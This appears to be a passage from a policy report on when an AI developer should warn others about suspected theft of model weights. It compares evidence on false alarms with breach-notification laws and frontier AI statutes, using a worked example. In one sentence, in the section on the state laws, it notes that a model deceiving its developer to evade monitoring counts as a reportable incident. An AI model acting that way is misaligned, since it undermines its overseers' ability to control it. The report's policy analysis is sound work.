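Chance alone does not explain the conflict, because Lim and colleagues' estimates are precise enough to rule out an effect of the actual false-alarm ratio as large as the one Trainor and colleagues found. The studies also measured different things. Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, Trainor and colleagues asked about a storm in the past month, Ripberger and colleagues asked about a hypothetical one, and Lim and colleagues asked about a past tornado warning that respondents might have remembered poorly. People may sincerely say that a false alarm would make them pay more attention to the next warning, and then not act when it comes.

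The studies also covered different places. For about 30% of Lim and colleagues' respondents, every tornado warning in their county over those five years had been a false alarm. If people stop distinguishing between bad and worse false-alarm records, a study confined to the Southeast could miss an effect that appears nationally.

People also define "false alarm" differently. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen, and 35% described a warning that nobody should have given, including a few who thought forecasters had lied. Someone in the first group could report many false alarms and still trust the forecaster. That may be why, in Lim and colleagues' surveys, people who thought false alarms were common did not think warnings were less accurate.

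False alarms probably weaken the response to tornado warnings somewhat, because the evidence from casualties and recent behaviour deserves more weight than what people say they would do. But these studies compare places whose experience of false alarms has differed for years, and none measures the damage from a single false alarm, which a developer would want to know. False alarms also explain little of what people do. In Lim and colleagues' surveys, false-alarm ratios and respondents' demographics together accounted for less than 20% of the variation in who took action.

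### Fewer false alarms or stated odds

An experimenter can avoid these problems by randomly assigning people to different false alarm rates. LeClerc and Joslyn did this in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), using a game in which participants kept a town's roads free of ice. The details come from the dissertation behind the paper, LeClerc's *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014). The 354 participants were students, and each played through 60 winter nights. Each night, they could pay $1,000 in game money to salt the roads or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. By the cost-loss rule, they should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

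A computer program advised some students to salt when the chance of freezing reached 10%, and others only when it reached 20%, 30% or 40%. Half of the advised students also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage. The table shows the average expected cost per night, so lower figures are better.

| Program advises salt at | Advice that was a false alarm | Cost if followed exactly | Students with advice only | Students with advice and probability |
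|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | $963 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | $920 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | $963 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | $1,138 | $1,042 | $997 |

Students who received the most false alarms and no probabilities did no better than a control group that had only the temperature forecast. They would have saved about $121 a night by following the program's advice exactly, but they didn't trust it enough. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that this cry wolf effect was moderate and, as far as LeClerc and Joslyn knew, the first found in a controlled experiment on weather decisions.

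Raising the program's threshold from 20% to 30% saved the students only $16 a night, which could easily have been chance. At 40% the advice was poor because the program failed to recommend salting on too many nights when it was worthwhile. Telling the students the probability, with the threshold left at 20%, saved $59 a night and made them more likely to follow the advice.

This is evidence against a developer holding back a justified notice to protect its reputation. The developer can state the odds instead. The experiment was limited because the students played for a few dollars and the false alarm rates covered a fairly narrow range. In experiments closer to real warnings, *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* similarly found that people understood the chance of a tornado better, and trusted the warning more, when it included a probability than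 when it showed only the outline of the warned area. But colour-coded maps led to several misunderstandings.

### When a stated probability makes people do less

A second experiment in LeClerc's dissertation is closer to a suspected theft because it includes one rare and expensive event. Players again salted roads for 60 nights, but on one night there was a chance of extreme cold (0°F or below), in which ordinary salt would not work. A special treatment cost $2,000, and going without it in extreme cold cost $12,000, so the treatment was worth buying once the chance reached 17%.

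One group saw only the forecast temperature. Another also saw the probability of extreme cold. A third saw how much greater the odds of extreme cold were than on a typical winter night, for example "13.5 times greater". No group received advice this time. The table shows how many of the 286 players bought the special treatment.

| Chance of extreme cold | Worth buying? | Temperature only | With probability | With comparison to a typical night |
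|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | 28% | 15% | 41% |
| 17% | Yes | 38% | 17% | 65% |
| 24% | Yes | 74% | 18% | 91% |
| 31% | Yes | 83% | 29% | 91% |

The players who saw a probability made the best decisions on ordinary nights but the worst when the stakes were highest. Even at a 31% chance of extreme cold, 71% of them did not use the treatment. They seem to have taken a low probability as a reason not to act, although the stakes justified acting.

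This is a serious problem for a notice that gives only a number. In the example, many recipients of the limited notice on day 2 could reasonably think that a warning with an 86% chance of being wrong can wait until next week. The comparison with a typical night got more people to act, but 41% of those who saw it bought the treatment when it wasn't worth the money. The comparison also requires a record of typical nights. LeClerc took this from about a century of weather data, but no developer has a comparable record of weight thefts.

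A better notice would give both a probability and advice on how to act on it, as the salt program did. The developer in the example could write that it puts the chance of theft at about one in seven, and that a vendor should start searching its code now if the search would cost less than a seventh of the loss it could prevent. Nobody has tested that wording on security teams.

### Apple's spyware notices

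Apple sends threat notifications to iPhone users it believes have been individually targeted with mercenary spyware, phone-hacking software that private companies sell, mostly to governments. It has sent them several times a year since 2021, to people in more than 150 countries. Most people will never get one, and the recipients are typically journalists, activists, politicians and diplomats.

Apple's support page, *About Apple threat notifications and protecting against mercenary spyware*, calls the notices "high-confidence alerts" but says the company's investigations "can never achieve absolute certainty". Apple doesn't tell recipients what prompted the notice, because that could help attackers avoid detection next time. It does recommend precautions, such as turning on Lockdown Mode (a setting that disables the features spyware most often exploits) and getting help from digital security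 specialists. These precautions take little effort, so a false alarm causes a recipient only some worry and inconvenience.

Apple used to be more open about its errors. In 2021 it said on its page that the signals behind the notices were often imperfect and incomplete, and that some notices might be false alarms. In October 2023 several Indian opposition politicians and journalists received notices. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called the information vague and cited Apple's statement about false alarms. Two months later, Amnesty International reported traces of Pegasus, spyware sold to governments, on the phones of two journalists in India who had received notices.

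The admission was true, but critics could easily quote it against the people Apple was trying to protect. Apple's current wording still admits doubt, but alongside a judgment that the notice is probably right. A developer could not honestly copy Apple's "high-confidence" on day 2 of the example, when it thinks theft is improbable. It could instead say that the notice is more likely than not a false alarm and explain in the same sentence why recipients should act anyway, which would leave critics less to quote out of context.

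Apple can also keep its reasons for sending a notice secret because outsiders can sometimes check whether the notice was right. Specialists can examine a recipient's phone, and over several years they have found spyware on enough phones that people trust the notices. A software vendor that hears about a possible theft of weights has nothing equivalent to examine. To be believed, the AI developer would have to share some of its evidence, at least in confidence. It could say that storage logs were missing and that enough data had left the network to include the weights, without naming the detection tools or the machines involved.

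### CISA's calls to ransomware victims

CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification Initiative warns organisations that criminals appear to be inside their networks and preparing a ransomware attack. The criminals often wait hours or days after breaking in before they lock or steal files, and CISA tries to reach the victim in that time. CISA gets tips from security researchers, internet infrastructure companies and firms that track criminal groups. Its regional staff then contact the organisation and tell it what to look for.

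CISA made more than 1,200 of these notifications in 2023 and more than 2,100 in 2024. It reported that many of the first 60 or so organisations it warned had found and removed the intruder before any files were locked or stolen. CISA hasn't published the proportion that looked and found nothing, and Apple doesn't publish a false alarm rate either, so data from these services can't resolve the disagreement between the tornado studies.

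Even so, the service is designed so that a false alarm takes little work to resolve. CISA calls one organisation about that organisation's network, and the staff there can check the claim against their records, often on the same day. If they find nothing, they have lost a few hours of work. After a limited notice about stolen weights, dozens of companies would be looking for attacks that might come at any time and through flaws that nobody has found yet.

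The service also depended heavily on one person. In December 2025 the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported that the employee chiefly responsible for it had left CISA after the government ordered him to transfer to another agency. CISA began 2026 without the official whom many of its sources knew and trusted. Researchers share uncertain tips more readily when they know who will handle them, so a developer has reason to get to know its contacts at agencies and vendors before it has anything to report.

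### A warning that a developer might send once

The tornado studies measure how people respond after many warnings. In Lim and colleagues' surveys, the average respondent's county had received about 12 or 13 tornado warnings in five years. A developer might send one notice about stolen weights in that time, or none. Recipients would have no false alarm ratio to judge it by, so they would rely on what they already thought of the company and of AI companies in general. If one developer's warning turned out to be false, recipients might trust a different developer's notice less because it would remind them of the false one.

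Recipients would also get much less feedback on whether a warning was right. People can look outside after a tornado warning, and the students in the salt experiment learned the temperature after every decision. If no attack follows a notice about stolen weights, the thief may have failed to copy them, may be keeping them for later, or may be using them where nobody has noticed. Many false alarms would never be exposed, which protects the developer's credibility, but a correct warning might also never be confirmed and so would not add to it.

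These differences make it hard to estimate the cost of lost credibility, but the developer can check how much that cost affects the decision. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the same recipients will later get a notice about a real theft, and that a false alarm now would reduce the benefit of that notice by a fifth. If a full response is worth $200 million, the expected loss is $4 million. Adding the full $4 million to the limited notice's $20 million cost raises the threshold for sending it from 10% to 12%, and the developer still sends it on day 2.

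If one false alarm halved the benefit of the next notice, the expected loss would be $10 million and the threshold would rise to 15%, so the developer would wait until day 4. None of the tornado studies shows that a single false alarm does that much damage. The fear that people will take later notices less seriously is therefore a weak reason to hold back a first confidential notice, though it becomes a better reason with each false alarm the same people receive.

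## Breach laws: how suspicion becomes a duty to report

A developer may stay quiet about stolen weights because most of the benefit of a warning goes to other people. Hospitals, banks and power companies have the same incentive to stay quiet after a break-in. Legislators wrote breach laws to overcome that incentive by requiring organisations to report an incident once they have enough evidence of it.

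Apart from a few recent statutes on frontier AI, these laws are not about model weights. But their drafters had to set thresholds for organisations that could not tell what an intruder had taken, and the developer in the example incident has the same problem. So it is worth working out what each law would require in the example if it covered weights.

A breach law has to deal with uncertainty about whether anyone took the data and whether the loss would hurt anyone. For customer records, harm is often the harder question, since a thief may never use a list of email addresses. For the weights in the example, the doubt is almost entirely about whether anyone took them.

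### A presumption of breach in US health law

HIPAA is the US health privacy law, and it covers hospitals, insurers and their contractors. The regulation's current text, in the eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information*, starts from a presumption. If someone acquires, accesses, uses or discloses patient data in a way the privacy rules forbid, that counts as a breach unless the organisation "demonstrates that there is a low probability" that the data were compromised. Its risk assessment must consider at least four factors:

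- the nature and extent of the data, including how easily someone could work out whose they are
- who used the data or received them
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed them
- how far the organisation has reduced the risk.

The organisation must notify the affected patients "without unreasonable delay" and at most 60 days after discovering the breach. If the breach affects 500 or more people, it must tell the health department, HHS, at the same time. If more than 500 of them live in one state, it must also tell the local media. The organisation records smaller breaches in a log and sends it to HHS once a year.

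Under HHS's original 2009 test, an incident was a breach only if it posed "a significant risk of financial, reputational, or other harm" to the patient (govinfo, *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information*, 2010). Most commenters on the rule liked this test, according to Bloomberg BNA, but others thought it gave organisations too much room to avoid notifying. The critics included some members of Congress (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New Omnibus Rule Released*, 2013). HHS replaced the test in 2013 because it was too subjective and produced inconsistent decisions (Crowell & Moring, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Regulations and Eliminates Risk of Harm Standard*). It had also found that some organisations set a much higher threshold for a breach than HHS intended (Healthcare Compliance Pros, *Determining Breaches Under HIPAA Omnibus*).

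An AI developer would have the same trouble with a harm test. Staff who didn't want to report could argue that a thief might lack the computers to run the model, or might only want to study it. Nobody could show they were wrong until an attack happened.

Suppose that HIPAA covered the weights in the example. The presumption would probably apply on day 1, when the team discovers the stolen login, although a lawyer could argue that reaching the system is different from accessing the files on it. The developer could not show that the intruder did not access the files, and the four factors would not help it much. The weights are dangerous, the intruder is a stranger, nobody knows whether the intruder read the files, and cancelling the login does not affect any copy already taken.

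On day 1 the team puts the probability of theft at 5%, which many people would call low. The regulation gives no figure for "low", but it requires the organisation to demonstrate that the probability is low. That would be hard to do with an estimate that reasonable colleagues would put anywhere between 1% and 20%. It would be harder still on day 2, when the estimate is 14% and 30 hours of logs are missing.

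HIPAA's presumption of a breach suits a suspected theft, but its 60-day limit is too long. In the cost-loss calculation, each day of delay reduced the limited notice's $200 million benefit by $10 million, so after 20 days the notice would prevent no losses. HIPAA also uses the same standard of evidence for notifying patients, HHS and the media. A law on weights that copied this single standard would require a public notice at a probability of 5% or 14%, although in the example a public notice is only worth its cost above 67%.

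Two smaller HIPAA provisions would transfer well to model weights. HIPAA does not require notice for data made unreadable to outsiders, for example by encryption. A developer that kept its weights encrypted, with the keys out of the intruder's reach, would have a good reason not to notify. HIPAA also requires an organisation to delay notice if a law enforcement official says that it would impede a criminal investigation or damage national security. A written request can set the length of the delay, but an oral one lasts at most 30 days. An agency trying to trace a stolen copy might well want the developer to keep quiet, and a similar rule would require it to request any delay beyond 30 days in writing.

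### What "aware" means under the GDPR

Under Article 33 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, an organisation must report a personal data breach to its national regulator within 72 hours of becoming "aware" of it, where feasible. It need not report if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is likely to be high, it must also tell the people affected. The threshold for telling the regulator is lower than the threshold for telling the people affected, which is consistent with the cost-loss rule's recommendation for weights. But both thresholds concern the harm a breach would do, and the organisation applies them only once it knows a breach has occurred.

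The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, says in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) that an organisation is aware of a breach when it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. After a first alert, the organisation may carry out a short investigation, during which it does not yet count as aware. The EDPB expects the investigation to begin as soon as possible and to take longer than usual only in exceptional cases. One respondent to the EDPB's consultation asked whether "short" meant a day, a week or a month, but the final guidelines give no number.

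This works well when a quick check will settle the question. In one of the EDPB's examples, an organisation detects a possible intrusion, checks its systems and confirms that the intruder accessed personal data, at which point it is aware of the breach. The guidelines are less clear about an organisation that checks and still cannot tell whether data was accessed.

The closest example is a lost USB stick holding unencrypted data. The organisation often cannot find out whether anyone read the data, but the EDPB says it must report the loss anyway, because losing access to the data is itself a breach. This reasoning does not apply to stolen weights, because the developer still has the originals.

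In the example, when the developer must report depends on what counts as the breach. The GDPR's definition includes unauthorised access, so if reaching the storage system is enough, the developer is aware on day 1 and must report by day 4. If the developer has to be reasonably certain that someone copied the weights, estimates of 5%, 14% and 39% are all too low. It might become aware on day 6, at 76%, and would then have until day 9 to report. If the analyst had never found the signs of file packaging, the estimate would have stayed at 39% and the reporting period might never have begun.

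Once the reporting period starts, the organisation doesn't need a complete account. It can report in phases if it gives reasons for the delay, and the EDPB expects this to be common after complex attacks that need long forensic work. According to Wyrick Robbins' *5 Key Takeaways from the EDPB’s Final Guidelines*, a separate set of EDPB examples shows that an organisation need not fully assess the risk before reporting. If the investigation later finds no breach, the organisation can tell the regulator, and the EDPB says there is no penalty for the false alarm. A developer would find it much easier to report a 14% suspicion if it had the same assurance.

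These rules may change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. LexBlog (2025) reports that organisations would have to notify regulators only of breaches likely to result in a high risk, and would have 96 hours instead of 72 to do so. They would use a common template and a single reporting platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

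The member states' governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes it as a mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament. In August, the Parliament's committees had still not decided on their position, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*. The 72-hour rule remains in force until the two sides agree.

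The proposed change would matter little for a law on weights. The theft of a model that can find unknown software flaws would be high risk by any definition, so the developer would still have to report it. The proposal also does not clarify how sure an organisation must be that a breach took place.

### Reasonable belief

Many American laws use reasonable belief as their threshold, which is met when the known facts would lead a reasonable person to think that an event occurred, even without proof. California's breach law, in force since 2003, covers residents whose data an unauthorised person acquired or is "reasonably believed" to have acquired. HIPAA uses similar words to identify which patients to notify.

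The standard requires that someone actually hold the belief and that the facts support it. A security chief with a bad feeling about a login does not meet the second requirement. A company may not meet the first if its logs plainly show a theft but its staff have not read them.

Neither part specifies a probability. The nearest guide is probable cause, the standard American police must meet before most arrests and searches, which also depends on what a reasonable person would believe from known facts. In *Texas v. Brown* (1983), four Supreme Court justices wrote that such a belief need not be "more likely true than false". If a court read a breach law the same way, a developer could reasonably believe a theft had occurred even if it thought this somewhat less likely than not, though a 5% chance would probably be too low.

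The most ambitious use of the standard is in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022. Covered organisations, such as power companies and hospitals, would have to report a serious incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. CISA accepts that an organisation may need to do a preliminary analysis before it can form a belief. In the commentary on its 2024 proposal, quoted in Mondaq's *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act*, CISA expected this analysis to take "hours, not days" and to be done by technical experts rather than executives.

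Under CISA's reading, the reporting clock would usually start when the people reading the logs come to believe an incident has occurred. This is useful for AI developers because if the clock started only once executives were convinced, concern for the share price could lead them to delay it by asking for more evidence.

A second threshold in the proposal could delay a report about weights. Only "substantial" incidents count, and an intrusion with no serious effect would not. The National Law Review explains that an organisation must report a substantial incident even before it has confirmed the cause. JD Supra lists incidents that would typically need no report, such as one where an attacker exploits a known flaw but the organisation quickly detects and removes them.

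On day 1 of the example, the developer could say that this describes its position, since it has cancelled the credential and knows of no harm. The missing logs on day 2 weaken that argument, though the developer still knows of no harm. Once the team finds the abnormal traffic on day 4, most people would consider it reasonable to believe the weights were stolen, even with the probability estimated at 39%, so the report would be due on day 7. If the team suspected that the faulty update caused both the gap in the logs and the traffic, its estimate would be 24%, and it would be much less clear whether that belief was reasonable.

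No company has to do any of this yet. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule and asked industry for more comments in June 2026, according to *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026). The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October. It was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), and does not appear to have come out since. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, from the law firm Wiley, notes that the draft is not public, so CISA may have changed the proposal's definitions. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. A company that reports voluntarily can ask for protection from disclosure, which removes one of the drawbacks of reporting to the government.

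### An early warning within 24 hours

NIS2, the EU's directive on the security of important services, sets a shorter deadline and requires less in the first report. An organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, stating, where applicable, whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it must send a fuller notification with a first assessment of how severe the incident is. The final report is due a month after that notification. The authority should reply to the early warning, within 24 hours if possible, and offer advice if the organisation wants it.

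An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, serious disruption, financial loss or damage to other people. A 2024 EU regulation sets more precise tests for cloud providers, data centres and some other digital businesses. Under one of them, an incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, the exfiltration of trade secrets. Unpublished model weights would almost certainly qualify as trade secrets.

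Under the regulation, an organisation becomes aware when an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty that a significant incident has occurred, which is nearly the same wording as the EDPB's. But the result in the example is very different, because on day 1 the developer is already certain that an intruder reached the system that holds the weights. Such an intrusion is capable of leading to exfiltration of the weights, so the developer doesn't have to estimate whether theft happened. The early warning would be due on day 2 and the fuller notification on day 4.

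NIS2's approach suits a suspected theft because it keeps a fairly high standard of proof but applies it to something the organisation can establish on the first day. Drafters could also get early reports by lowering the standard of proof, but they would then have to argue over what "suspicion" means. A clause in US defence contracts gets a similar result to NIS2 by defining a compromise to include cases where copying of information to unauthorised media "may have occurred", with a report due within 72 hours of discovery. Starks (2026) reports in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish* that a 72-hour deadline is also coming for other federal contractors that handle sensitive information.

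NIS2 also comes closer than the other laws to requiring a limited notice. If a significant cyber threat could affect the users of an organisation's service, the organisation must tell them what they can do about it. In the example, though, software vendors and DNA synthesis firms most need a warning, and many of them will not be the developer's customers.

### What happens when the records are missing

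The table applies each law to the example as though it covered weights. The dates are the latest allowed. All the laws except the US defence clause and the CIRCIA proposal also require organisations to act without undue or unreasonable delay.

| Law | What starts the clock | Start in the example | First report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Forbidden access, unless the organisation shows a low probability of compromise | Day 1 | Day 61 |
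| GDPR | Reasonable certainty of a breach | Day 1 if reaching the storage is enough, day 6 if not | Day 4 or day 9 |
| CIRCIA proposal | Reasonable belief in a substantial incident | Day 4 | Day 7 |
| NIS2 | Reasonable certainty of an incident capable of serious harm | Day 1 | Day 2 |
| US defence clause | Discovery of an incident in which copying may have occurred | Day 1 | Day 4 |

The laws differ most in how they treat an organisation that does not know what happened because it kept poor records. Under HIPAA, the organisation must show that it sent every required notice or that there was no breach. A hospital that can use complete logs to prove that nobody opened the files need not notify anyone, but it usually has to notify if its logs have a gap. Keeping logs for longer therefore gives a hospital a better chance of not having to notify its patients.

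Under a rule based on belief or certainty, poor records can have the opposite effect. If the developer in the example had kept no traffic records, it would never have found the abnormal transfer on day 4, and its estimate would have stayed at 14%. It might then never have had to report under CIRCIA, even though its security would have been worse.

Lawmakers and regulators have tried to close this gap in different ways. HIPAA treats a breach as discovered on the first day that the organisation knew of it or would have known "by exercising reasonable diligence". The organisation is also treated as knowing whatever any employee or agent knew, except the person who committed the breach. If an analyst had noticed the strange login on day 1 and told nobody until day 5, the reporting period would still have started on day 1.

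The GDPR requires organisations to have measures to establish immediately whether a breach has taken place. If an organisation is slow to investigate and a breach becomes apparent, the EDPB says regulators may treat the delay as a failure to notify. The fine can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. The threat of a fine is less effective for thefts of model weights, because they may never become apparent.

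CIRCIA has no diligence clause. If CISA has reason to think an organisation failed to report, it can request information and then issue a subpoena. But it first has to hear of the incident from someone else, which is unlikely when even the developer is unsure what happened. CISA's expectation that the analysis takes hours would help only once someone had started the analysis.

Many developers keep weights on a cloud provider's machines, so the provider may see an intruder before the developer does. Under the GDPR, a company that processes data for another must tell it of a breach without undue delay, and the EDPB says the processing company need not assess the risk first. The customer counts as aware of the breach once it has been told. A similar duty for cloud providers would stop them from delaying a report of suspected weight theft while their lawyers review it.

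A law on weights could combine HIPAA's burden of proof with NIS2's timing. The developer would have to report to the government within 24 hours of the intruder reaching the storage system. It could close the case early only by showing that the weights did not leave. On day 1 of the example it could not show that, and by day 2 it would have lost the records it needed to try.

### Whether low thresholds produce too many reports

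One objection to a duty to report suspicions is that organisations will report everything. Their security staff would be filling in forms during a crisis, and the agency might overlook the one report that mattered.

There is good evidence that low thresholds produce many reports. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the British version of the GDPR, received about 14,000 breach reports in the law's first year, up from about 3,300 the year before. In *GDPR: One Year On* (2019), the office reported that more than 82% of the cases it had closed needed no action from the organisation. In September 2018, its deputy commissioner, James Dipple-Johnstone, said that about 500 organisations a week were calling its breach line. Roughly a third of them decided, after talking to an official, that they had nothing they needed to report. He said some organisations were over-reporting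 because they thought they had to report everything.

CISA forecast in 2024 that its rule would produce at least 210,000 reports by 2033, according to Morrison Foerster's *CISA’s Very Broad Proposed Rule for “Critical Infrastructure” Entities*, and the law firm expected far more. If reporting had started in 2026, CISA's figure would have averaged about 26,000 reports a year, or 72 a day.

These figures are weaker evidence about suspected thefts than they seem, because a report that needs no further action may still describe a real breach. If a clerk emails a patient's letter to the wrong address, the breach is real, but the regulator may have nothing to add once the clerk's employer has dealt with it. The Commissioner's figures mostly show that organisations report many minor breaches. Neither those figures nor CISA's forecast shows how many organisations reported a breach that never happened.

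Industry also objects mostly to the scope, burden and overlap of reporting rules, not to the standard of evidence. Mascellino reports that many comments on the CIRCIA proposal asked for a narrower scope, less burden and closer alignment with other federal rules. *GAO report spotlights industry’s concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations* (Geller, 2026) describes similar complaints from three infrastructure sectors about conflicting and redundant requirements. A company that has to describe one incident to five agencies in five formats has a fair grievance, but raising the standard of evidence would not fix it, and a single form would help more.

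Regulators can also keep the volume down by sorting reports by severity. In 2022 HHS received 626 reports of breaches affecting 500 or more people and nearly 64,000 reports of smaller ones. The small ones can wait for the annual log, so regulators can focus on a large breach in the week it happens.

A law on weights would produce far fewer reports, because it would apply only to the few companies that hold dangerous models, and only to intrusions that reached the systems where they store the weights. Suppose ten developers each had one such intrusion a month, which is probably too many. They would send 120 reports a year, fewer than CISA expected to receive every two days. At the example's cost of $0.5 million per government report, those would cost $60 million a year. An early report of a real theft was worth $100 million in the example, so the reports would pay for themselves if one in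 200 involved a real theft, which is one theft every 20 months.

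## Laws and bills on frontier AI: what they require when theft is only suspected

Three American states have laws that require developers to report the theft of model weights, but only once the theft has led to death or injury. The developer in the example would therefore not have to report anything, even with proof that the weights had been stolen. A voluntary European code and two bills in the US Congress don't have that condition, but their wording is unclear about when a developer that only suspects a theft must report it.

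### The six texts

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law covering models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and it is already in force (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York enacted the RAISE Act that December and amended it in 2026. The amended law's provisions relevant to theft are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) and *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The enacted text is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

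The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Developers can meet this duty by following a voluntary code. Its security chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), sets the reporting deadlines in Measure 9.3.

Both federal bills are from the U.S. House of Representatives. Nathaniel Moran of Texas sponsors the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), drafted on 23 June, and Jay Obernolte of California sponsors the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), drafted on 22 July. Neither appears to have become law, and Congress could still change their wording.

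| Text | What counts, for weights | Standard of evidence | Harm condition | First report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration | "Discovering" the incident | Death or bodily injury | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Same as California | Determination or reasonable belief | Death or bodily injury | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
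| SB 315 (Illinois) | Same as California | Reasonable belief | Death or bodily injury | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| EU Code, Measure 9.3 | Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration | Awareness, or reasonable suspicion of the model's causal role | None for exfiltration | 5 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Unauthorised access, theft, a credible attempt, or evidence of exfiltration | Knowledge or reasonable belief | None | 7 days | Secretary of Commerce |
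| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration | Reasonable belief | None | 72 hours | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |

### What the harm condition does to a silent theft

New York gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. For weights, such an incident means unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration "that results in death or bodily injury". The deadline therefore applies only if the developer reasonably believes both that someone got at the weights and that this killed or injured someone.

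The evidence in the example bears only on the first of these. By day 6 the team puts the probability of theft at 76%, but it has no reason to think that anybody has been hurt. If the cloud provider then found a complete copy of the weights in a stranger's account, the developer would be practically certain of the theft but would still owe New York no report. The low standard of evidence would not change this, because the developer has to believe that harm has occurred, and none has yet.

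The 72 hours might never start, even after an attack that used the stolen model, because a thief would run the copy on machines the developer cannot see. If hackers used it to shut down a hospital's systems months later and a patient died, investigators would have to work out that an AI model had found the flaw the hackers exploited, and then which model it was. The developer would have no grounds to connect the death to its missing logs until they had done so.

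Much of the likely damage would not count either. The model in the example is best at finding software flaws, and a thief who used it to empty bank accounts would injure nobody. All three state laws have a separate category for harm from a "catastrophic risk", which can include more than $1 billion of property damage in a single incident, but a cyberattack qualifies only if the model acted with no meaningful human oversight. If a criminal directed the stolen model step by step, the harm could fall outside that category however much he stole.

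Each law also gives developers 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, so with stolen weights it can't apply until someone has been hurt. That excludes the theft of a model that might help someone make a biological weapon if no one has been hurt yet, though this sounds like the case the drafters had in mind. A deadline for imminent risks still makes sense under this reading, because a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring also counts as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is hurt.

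A developer can still voluntarily report a theft that has hurt nobody. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where developers and members of the public can report incidents in confidence. However, SB 53's exemption from public records requests covers reports "of a critical safety incident", and such a theft is not one. The developer might have to rely on some other exemption to keep its report private.

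### How the condition got into the laws

*SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes an early version of the bill that had no harm condition. That version counted any unauthorised access to a foundation model's weights, or any exfiltration of them, as an incident. It would also have made large developers publish the steps they would take after an incident, including whom they would notify and when.

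Both provisions had changed by September. The committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), for a hearing on 11 September, lists amendments made "to address opposition concerns", including one that limits some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. Under the final law, developers must describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but they no longer have to state whom they would notify. According to the same analysis, the reporting system is meant to ensure that potential harms are "identified and mitigated before escalating into catastrophes", but a report on stolen weights that is due only after a death can do little to achieve that.

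In New York, the governor and legislature disagreed over the reporting deadline and the standard of evidence. The legislature's original bill, as published by the New York State Senate, counted the theft, unauthorised access or escape of weights as an incident when it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul wanted something closer to California's law. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), her proposal gave companies 15 days to report and covered only incidents that had definitely taken place, but legislative leaders won back the 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief standard. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents both as protections that go beyond California's.

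Counsel Stack's copy of the law from before the 2026 amendment still has the older definition. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how the amendment brought New York's text closer to California's, and the amended definition includes California's harm condition. So the legislators kept the trigger they had fought for, but it now applies to almost no incidents involving weights. Illinois enacted the same combination of trigger and harm condition three months after New York's amended text appeared.

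### The case against narrow triggers, and the case for them

Arnold and Llerena (2026) criticised all three laws in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, shortly after the July break-in at Hugging Face, which the laws arguably did not cover. They write that if developers report only massive damage or loss of life, governments learn little that they would not know anyway. They argue that developers should have to report model theft and loss of control even when no harm has followed. They also object to requiring a report only after the developer has established contested facts, since regulators collect reports to find out the facts.

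Their first point applies only partly to weight theft. Everyone would hear about a deadly attack, but perhaps only the developer would know that a stolen model could be behind it, so a report made after the deaths could still help investigators. It would come too late for a software vendor that could have fixed the flaw before the attack.

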